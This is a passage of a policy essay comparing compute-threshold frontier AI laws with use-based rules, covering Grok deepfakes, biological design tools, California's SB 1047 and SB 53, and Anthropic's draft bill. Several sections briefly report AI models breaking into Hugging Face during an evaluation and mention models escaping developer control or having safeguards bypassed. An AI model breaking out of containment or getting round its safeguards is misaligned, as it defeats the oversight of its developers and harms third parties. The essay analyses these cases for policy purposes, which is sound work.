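Epoch AI has estimated the training compute of Grok 4, xAI's main language model at the time, at about 5 × 10^26 FLOP, above every threshold now in force. xAI has not disclosed how much it used for the image generator, which may be much smaller. Either way, how many people can use a product reveals little about the size of its model. *Grok in deep trouble over deepfakes?* (2026), from the law firm CMS, points out that building Grok into X gave it a much wider audience. Even if the image generator was above the compute threshold, the American frontier laws would not have helped the victims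 much, because the laws' definition of catastrophic risk does not cover sexualised images.

The episode also complicates the IWF's findings. Committed offenders avoided Grok because it could expose them, but many ordinary users posted their requests in public. Those users were on X, so rules for open-weight models would not have covered them, while offenders working offline would fall outside rules for large platforms.

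### Biological design tools

Deepfake models harm one or a few people at a time, whereas the fear with biological design tools is a single event that harms a great many. Scientists use these tools to predict or design proteins, genomes and other biological structures. In *How the UK Government should address the misuse risk*, Smith, Rose and colleagues at the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, describe them as narrow but highly capable. Zakaria (2026) notes in *Global Risk Index*, a presentation from the research institute RAND Europe, that the same tools could speed up work on drugs and vaccines or help someone develop a new pathogen.

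Some of these tools are large for biological models but still fall below the general thresholds. EvolutionaryScale, a biology start-up, reported using just over 10^24 FLOP to train its protein model ESM3, about a tenth of the EU threshold and a hundredth of the American one. ESM3 would have exceeded the revoked executive order's 10^23 threshold for biological models. The state laws would not cover such a specialised model at any size, because they apply only to models trained on broad data for general use.

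In 2025, RAND and the Centre for Long-Term Resilience published an index rating AI biological tools on how much their abilities could assist misuse, how mature they were and how easily people could obtain them. They placed 13 of the 57 leading tools in the group most in need of action, and eight of those 13 were fully open source. Epoch AI found safeguards in only 3% of 375 biological AI models. RAND has since begun a follow-up project, described in *Risk Index Observatory (RIO) for AI Biological Tools*.

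Manlangit, Sorensen and colleagues object in *AI-enabled Biological Tool Policy Dashboard* that the index does not name the tools it assessed or show which national rules cover them. There is a good reason for secrecy, since a public ranking could help someone looking for a dangerous tool, but it also prevents other researchers from checking the ratings. A high rating also doesn't measure the likelihood of an attack, which would still require materials, laboratory skills and the intention to cause harm. No publicly known attack has involved such a tool.

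Frontier models may reduce the skill needed to use biological tools. *Frontier AI Agents and Biological Tools* (2026), a brief from the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body, focuses on what happens when AI agents use these tools. It leaves out many defensive and analytic tools because the risks differ so much. If an agent can operate a difficult tool for a user with little training, the danger comes from the combination, and testing either the frontier model or the biological tool alone could miss it.

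### What incident counts miss

An incident enters the record of AI harm only if someone notices it, connects it to AI and reports it. This limits what can be inferred from the fact that deepfakes, fraud and discrimination dominate the record, which critics of frontier rules sometimes take as a reason for regulators to put their effort there. People refused a loan may never learn that a model scored them, and a fake picture rarely comes with the name of the model that made it. Databases built from news reports will also contain more about a product as famous as Grok than about an obscure fraud tool. In the first half of 2026, British children filed 420 reports of sexual images of themselves that they believed were faked, compared with 397 in all of 2025, according to CADE's *Reports of fake sexual images involving children rise in the UK* (2026). These figures include images altered with ordinary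 editing software.

The record is even weaker evidence about rare catastrophes. Suppose there were a 1% chance each year of an AI-assisted attack that killed 20,000 people. The expected toll would be 200 deaths a year, but the chance of no attack in ten years would be 0.99^10, or about 90%. Four years without an attack would be 96% likely at that risk and 99.96% likely if the risk were a hundred times lower, so a clean four-year record is little help in telling the two risks apart.

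But the 1% is invented, and multiplying an invented probability by enough deaths can justify almost any rule. Defenders of frontier duties need other evidence, such as tests of what models can do and near misses like the Hugging Face break-in.

### Whether catastrophic risk crowds out present harm

The critics also argue that talk of catastrophe draws attention away from people AI is already hurting. Hoes and Gilardi (2025), in *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, tested this in three online experiments with 10,800 participants in the United States and Britain. Participants read news headlines that presented AI as a catastrophic threat, described its immediate harms or emphasised its benefits, then rated how worried they were about various risks. The catastrophic headlines increased concern about catastrophe without reducing concern about immediate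 harms, which worried participants more throughout.

The experiments are good evidence against one version of the distraction claim, that frightening headlines make people care less about bias or misinformation, at least in the short term. A LessWrong post, *Worries about AI are usually complements not substitutes*, goes too far in treating the result as proof that the whole claim is false. Although people can worry about two problems at once, a regulator with 50 staff cannot assign all of them to both. The Bletchley critics were complaining about who got a seat and what was on the agenda, and both were limited.

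Regulators do sometimes choose between addressing present harms and preventing catastrophes. When the British government renamed its AI Safety Institute the AI Security Institute in February 2025, it said the institute would concentrate on the most serious risks and would not focus on bias or freedom of speech. But it also set up a team there to study criminal misuse, including AI-generated child abuse imagery, which is a present harm too. Ministers may have made these changes for political reasons rather than out of fear of catastrophe.

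## Whether duties should fall on developers or on uses

Deepfakes, cloned voices and biased benefit checks all came from particular uses of AI, and a small model was often enough to produce them. That seems a good reason to regulate the uses rather than the models. Andrew Ng, a computer scientist who co-founded the Google Brain research team, made this case to the US Senate in late 2023.

*Written Statement of Andrew Ng Before the U.S. Senate AI Insight Forum* distinguishes technology from applications. An electric motor is a technology, while a blender or an electric car is an application. A 100-horsepower motor can do more damage than a 2-horsepower one, but either could run equipment in a bioweapons laboratory, so horsepower is a poor guide to danger. Ng thinks the compute used to train a model is a similarly poor guide. Regulators can work out what they want from a medical device or a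 loan-scoring program, but nobody can list everything people will do with a motor.

Ng's *Blenders Versus Bombs* (2024) extends the comparison to liability, arguing that if motor makers had to answer for every harmful use, they would close or make motors too weak to be useful. Nobody knows how to build a model that users cannot adapt to harmful ends. Anyone can retrain an open-weight model to remove its safety training, and carefully worded prompts can get around the safeguards on closed ones.

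Ng still wants stricter duties for companies whose applications reach more people, because a chatbot with 100 million users can do far more harm than one with 100. A test based on reach would have covered Grok, whatever the size of its image generator.

The motor comparison fails when the model supplies the dangerous part. A motor provides the same rotation in a blender as in a bomb, but a model that gives expert help with a pathogen provides knowledge its user lacked, and the developer can test for that before release. Ng's point about retraining also weakens his own argument, because if nobody can keep safeguards on an open-weight model after release, the decision to release it is the last chance to prevent some kinds of misuse.

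His argument also depends on how likely he thinks catastrophe is. He gave the Senate a rough estimate of one in ten million for the chance that a rogue AI causes human extinction over a century. He got this by multiplying a 0.1% chance that a leading system adopts that goal, a 1% chance that other systems fail to stop it and a 1% chance that it gains the means. He called the calculation hypothetical. Even if it is right, it has little bearing on the state frontier laws, which also cover far smaller disasters.

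### What use-based laws can reach

A use-based rule applies because of what an AI system does, whatever its size. Four examples show how differently legislators can write one.

| Law | Trigger | Status, December 2026 | Small-model harms it can reach |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act, risk tiers | A banned practice, or a listed use such as hiring, credit or public benefits | First bans began in February 2025; most high-risk duties start in December 2027 | Biased or opaque scoring of claimants, applicants and borrowers |
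| China's generative AI measures | Offering a service to the public in mainland China | In force since August 2023 | Harmful output from public chat, image and voice services |
| Colorado's AI law | Automated decisions about jobs, loans, housing and similar matters | Legislators replaced the 2024 law in May 2026; the new version takes effect on 1 January 2027 | Unexplained or mistaken automated decisions |
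| US TAKE IT DOWN Act | Publishing intimate images without consent, including AI fakes | Criminal ban since May 2025; platforms' removal duty since May 2026 | Sexual deepfakes, once someone posts them |

The AI Act bans a few practices, such as social scoring. For high-risk uses, it sets duties on data quality, record-keeping and human oversight. For chatbots and deepfakes, it mainly requires disclosure, and it adds no new duties for most other uses. A system like the Dutch benefits model would be high-risk whatever its size. The tax authority would have to assess the system's effect on people's rights, and families could demand an explanation of a decision based on it.

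Rules triggered by how AI is used can still place duties on the companies that supply it. Most of the AI Act's high-risk duties fall on the provider, the company that puts a system on the market for a high-risk use. In May 2026 EU negotiators postponed those duties, which were due to apply from August 2026. They also agreed to ban, from December 2026, AI systems for making child abuse material or sexual images of real people without their consent. The ban applies to companies that market such systems, whatever the size of the model.

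The Act's duties for deployers do not apply to people using AI for personal, non-professional purposes, such as a teenager who makes a fake nude of a classmate at home. In the United States, the TAKE IT DOWN Act applies to that teenager if the image goes online, but it does not cover making the image in private. Platforms must remove a posted image within 48 hours of a valid request. The law's definition requires nudity or sexual conduct, so it would not cover many of the Grok pictures of people in underwear.

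China's measures make providers responsible for what their services generate. Providers whose services could sway public opinion must also pass a security assessment and register their algorithms. The measures require output to uphold "core socialist values", so they serve as political censorship as well as consumer protection. The measures exempt research and internal use that does not serve the public.

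The law firm Foley (2024) noted that Colorado's 2024 law covered AI systems based on their business sector or application, while SB 1047, California's bill of the same year, covered them based on their complexity. The Colorado law would have required developers and deployers to take reasonable care against algorithmic discrimination. Legislators postponed it, then replaced it before it took effect with a narrower law focused on notice, explanations and human review. Use-based rules can therefore be as hard to keep in place as frontier rules.

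### What deployers cannot fix

A bank that rents a general-purpose model can test its answers and decide when a person should check them, but it usually cannot inspect the training data or remove a dangerous ability. If a thousand companies rent the same flawed model, each may have to find the flaw separately, while the developer could fix it for all of them at once.

Once a model's weights are openly released, nobody, including the developer, can recall the copies other people have downloaded. The law offers little help, because open-source licences are permanent and irrevocable by design. GitHub explained this in June 2026 when it joined Hugging Face, Mozilla and Black Forest Labs in opposing a licence-revocation provision in a California bill. The coalition was defending open source, but the irrevocability of these licences also makes checks before release more important.

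Harm can also occur before a model has an application to regulate, as in the Hugging Face break-in. None of the four use-based laws above is designed to cover internal testing, and the Chinese measures expressly exempt it.

In a letter written with Hugging Face and the open-source research group EleutherAI, Mozilla (2024) offers the useful principle that responsibility should be divided according to each party's ability to cause or mitigate harm. Under this principle, responsibility falls on the tax authority in the Dutch benefits scandal, and on the developer when a model with a dangerous ability is about to become downloadable.

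### California's SB 1047

The three organisations wrote their letter about SB 1047, which State Senator Scott Wiener introduced in February 2024. The final text, in AGORA's *Safe and Secure Innovation for Frontier AI Act (SB 1047)* (2024), covered a model only if its training used more than 10^26 operations and cost over $100 million at average cloud prices. The bill required the developer to secure the model against theft, write a safety protocol and be able to shut the model down before training began. It barred the developer from releasing a model that posed an unreasonable risk of critical harm, such as mass casualties or $500 million in damage from a cyberattack on infrastructure. Yearly outside audits were to start in 2026.

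The cost test would have mattered more as computing got cheaper. Suppose an Nvidia H100 chip rents for $2 an hour and performs 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second. A run of 10^26 operations would then take about 69 million chip-hours and cost $139 million. At half the price per operation, it would cost $69 million and fall outside the bill. A state agency could have changed the compute figures from 2027, but not the dollar figures, according to the *SB 1047 Section-By-Section Summary*.

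A company that fine-tuned a covered model became the developer of a new one if it used at least 3 × 10^25 operations and spent more than $10 million. Otherwise, the original developer kept its duties, which included testing for the risks of later modifications such as fine-tuning and the removal of safeguards. The shutdown duty covered only copies the developer controlled, so a company that released open weights did not have to shut down copies controlled by others.

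### The open-source objections

The Mozilla letter compared a general-purpose model to a word processor, whose maker cannot promise that nobody will use it to write a ransom note. It also argued that open models let small companies build products cheaply and let outside researchers test the models for faults. A coalition letter published by R Street, a think tank, said the bill would gradually phase out open-source AI near the frontier.

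Ng's second letter on the bill, in his newsletter *AI's Cloudy Path to Zero Emissions, Amazon's Agent Builders, Claude's UI Advance*, was mainly about small teams. He feared that developers would have to certify compliance with vague rules under penalty of perjury, and that an unelected board could lower the fine-tuning threshold until small groups needed auditors.

Amendments in August 2024 addressed much of this by removing the perjury penalty, replacing "reasonable assurance" with the more familiar legal standard of reasonable care, and adding the $10 million minimum for fine-tuning. Zvi Mowshowitz's *Guide to SB 1047* points out that developers below the dollar amounts had essentially no duties, and that changing this would require a new law. The psychologist and AI critic Gary Marcus had already replied to Ng in *The misguided backlash against California’s SB-1047*, saying that makers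 of cars, aeroplanes and medicines routinely accept liability.

After those changes, the claim that SB 1047 would burden hobbyists was weak. But small teams depend on large companies to give away expensive models. Meta's Llama 3.1 405B was below the bill's compute threshold, but a successor might have exceeded it, and Meta could have kept that model private rather than be held responsible for what others did with it. The bill could therefore have hurt small developers without regulating them. A serious duty of care would sometimes prevent an open release near the frontier, so the bill's supporters had to argue that having fewer such releases was acceptable.

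### Newsom's veto

The legislature passed the bill, but Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed it on 29 September 2024. Newsom (2024) wrote in *SB 1047 Veto Message* that a law aimed only at the most expensive models could give the public "a false sense of security", because smaller, specialised models might prove equally or more dangerous. He also objected that the bill applied strict standards to even the most basic functions of a large system, without considering whether a system worked in a high-risk setting, made critical decisions or handled sensitive data.

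Biological design tools support Newsom's first point, since the most worrying ones were trained with far fewer than 10^26 operations. But that is a reason to cover more models, and his veto left the large ones uncovered too. His second point concerns a different kind of harm. A hiring tool needs rules on discrimination whether or not another law requires its developer to test whether its models could help someone make biological weapons. Newsom had signed more than a dozen bills on specific AI risks that month, so he was already using both approaches.

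In 2025, a year after vetoing SB 1047, Governor Newsom signed SB 53, which has the same compute threshold and no test based on how a model is used. SB 53 mainly requires disclosure, whereas SB 1047 would have forbidden some releases. This suggests that he objected more to how demanding SB 1047's duties were than to its use of compute.

### Who backed which rules

Ng told the Senate that large companies exaggerate AI's dangers to win licensing and reporting rules that would "pull up the ladder" behind them. He was accusing them of regulatory capture, in which an industry, or part of one, shapes rules to serve itself. If regulatory capture explained frontier regulation, we would expect the largest AI companies to have supported SB 1047.

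Fortune (2024) counted much of Big Tech among the critics of California's AI bill, SB 1047, along with start-ups and the investors Y Combinator and Andreessen Horowitz. Fortune later reported that Meta's chief AI scientist, Yann LeCun, opposed the bill, while Elon Musk, who owned xAI, said California should probably pass it. According to The Decoder, Anthropic asked for changes and then broadly supported the bill despite some reservations. The academics Geoffrey Hinton and Yoshua Bengio, who had no large AI company to protect, also supported it.

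OpenAI (2024) opposed the bill in a letter to Wiener, saying that frontier models raised national security questions for the federal government. It suggested that states address deepfakes and bias in hiring instead. That division has merits, but it would also have directed state rules at uses, leaving many of the duties to other companies. People and companies can support use-based rules out of self-interest, just as they can support frontier rules. Ng also has business interests, as head of the start-up investor AI Fund and a member of Amazon's board.

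The companies split again over SB 53. In August 2025 OpenAI urged Newsom to align California with federal standards. Anthropic (2025) endorsed the bill the next month, praising it for exempting start-ups and favoring disclosure over SB 1047's technical mandates. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told KQED that the company did not want to stifle competition "or even just be accused of stifling competition".

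Industry influence is easier to see in how legislators weakened SB 53. The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 53 (Wiener)* (2025) lists changes they made to address opponents' concerns. They dropped independent audits, cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million and raised the revenue threshold for heavier duties from $100 million to $500 million. They also limited some categories of reportable incident to those that cause actual harm. The higher revenue threshold helped medium-sized companies, but the other changes helped the largest ones as well.

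In August 2026, a month after its models broke into Hugging Face, OpenAI asked California to strengthen the law. *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought* (Constantin, 2026) reports that the company wanted SB 53 to cover frontier models during training and evaluation, and to require developers to monitor them for serious incidents. OpenAI proposed defining these incidents as conduct that could bypass a third party's security and compromise its confidential information. That definition would exclude a model that tampered only with its developer's own systems, although OpenAI separately asked for stronger protection of internal controls. The proposal would fill a gap, and OpenAI would bear some of the cost, but the company also had a strong reason to look cooperative at the time.

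The large laboratories disagree too often for any of this to fit a single plan to shut out small companies. Most recently, they disagreed over a Massachusetts proposal to require outside evaluations every four months, as reported in The Information's *Anthropic Splits From Google, OpenAI Over State AI Safety Bill*.

### Anthropic's draft bill

In June 2026 Amodei wrote that the release of unsafe frontier models should be "blocked or reversed" (Axios, *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI*, 2026). On 16 October Politico published a confidential draft bill that Anthropic had been showing to members of Congress. The draft would regulate models trained with more than 10^25 operations, a tenth of the American states' threshold.

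Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Quietly Pitches Congress a Draft AI Safety Bill, Politico Reports* (2026) describes a draft bill that would let the government block a model only if the model posed a foreseeable, imminent risk of harm on the scale that California's law calls catastrophic. The risk would have to come from a biological weapon, a cyberattack or a model escaping its developer's control. Independent evaluators would register with the Commerce Department and report any such risk within 72 hours. Laboratories could pay the evaluators, provided the payment did not depend on the result.

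Safety advocates called Anthropic's draft bill too weak. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, compares it unfavourably with the FRONTIER Act, which would license outside verifiers. Under Anthropic's draft, evaluators could certify themselves, so they might compete to offer the cheapest and least demanding review. To block a model, the Commerce Department would have to persuade a federal court, which would not have to defer to the department or the evaluators. The draft would also override state frontier laws without letting the department set standards to replace them. Hashim credits it with better provisions on security and on models that escape containment.

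Anthropic had reason to want a court involved, since the Commerce Department had forced it to withdraw two models in June. A court could protect any developer from arbitrary orders. But Anthropic's draft bill would require the court to consider the harm that blocking a model would do to the developer, its users and the public, but not the harm of leaving the model available. This is hard to defend on safety grounds. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic to rewrite part of its leaked AI bill after safety backlash*, reports that Anthropic said it would rewrite the wording on state laws after the criticism.

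David Sacks, a venture capitalist and former AI adviser to President Trump, made the opposite criticism of the draft, writing that it would eventually "sweep in most of Silicon Valley" (quoted in 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns*, 2026). In November he argued that large laboratories could absorb the costs more easily than small ones, and said the threshold was about 100 times below the leading models, which he associated with 10^27 operations (EconoTimes, *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs*).

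At the chip prices assumed above, 10^25 operations would cost about $14 million, which a well-funded start-up can afford. The number of models above that level is rising quickly, so Sacks is right about the trend. "Most of Silicon Valley" is an exaggeration, because most start-ups build on other companies' models and never train one that large. His factor of 100 also makes the threshold look further from the frontier than it is, since some of Anthropic's frontier models were trained with fewer than 10^26 operations.

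Sacks and the safety advocates could both be right, because a badly written law could burden too many developers and still fail to stop a dangerous release. The law's threshold determines how many companies it covers, and its other provisions determine what they must do.

### Exempting small models or small companies

Exemptions matter to small companies because compliance has fixed costs. If audits and paperwork cost $1 million a year, that would be 5% of revenue for a company with $20 million in sales and 0.01% for one with $10 billion. A low threshold with no exemption could help large companies by raising their rivals' costs, as Sacks fears.

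An exemption for small models can also help large companies, because it covers every model below the threshold, whoever developed it. A company could distil its strongest model into a cheaper one, sell that to hundreds of millions of people and owe no frontier duties for it. The exemption also makes the law easier for the industry to accept, because the companies subject to it can say that it spares start-ups. Anthropic gained in both ways from SB 53. It could support a law that spared small competitors, and most of its own 2026 models fell below the compute threshold. That does not show that Anthropic sought the threshold for this reason, and when it endorsed the bill, it warned that some powerful models might escape regulation.

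### Revenue and spending as triggers

A trigger based on the developer would close that gap. Once a company was large enough, its duties would extend to its small models, distilled models and systems still in testing. Such a trigger would have covered OpenAI during the Hugging Face evaluation without anyone having to establish how much compute its models had used, though the law would still have needed a suitable definition of an incident.

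None of the American frontier laws uses a developer's revenue or AI spending in place of a compute threshold. California's law selects developers by compute, then uses revenue to narrow the group. Revenue alone would be a poor test because it would cover a supermarket chain that trains a model to forecast demand. Spending on AI development is closer to what regulators care about, but companies would argue over which salaries, chips and data to count.

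Revenue also lags behind investment. Safe Superintelligence, a start-up founded by OpenAI's former chief scientist Ilya Sutskever, had raised about $3 billion by April 2025 without selling a product. California's upper tier would miss such a company, as would the FRONTIER Act's large tier, which counts spending but also sets a minimum for revenue. A rule that made either spending or revenue sufficient would cover it.

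Rules based on a company's size will not cover someone who makes a deepfake add-on with 20 photographs, or a university laboratory that publishes a risky biological design tool. Rules for those cases have to depend on the tool's purpose or what someone does with it.
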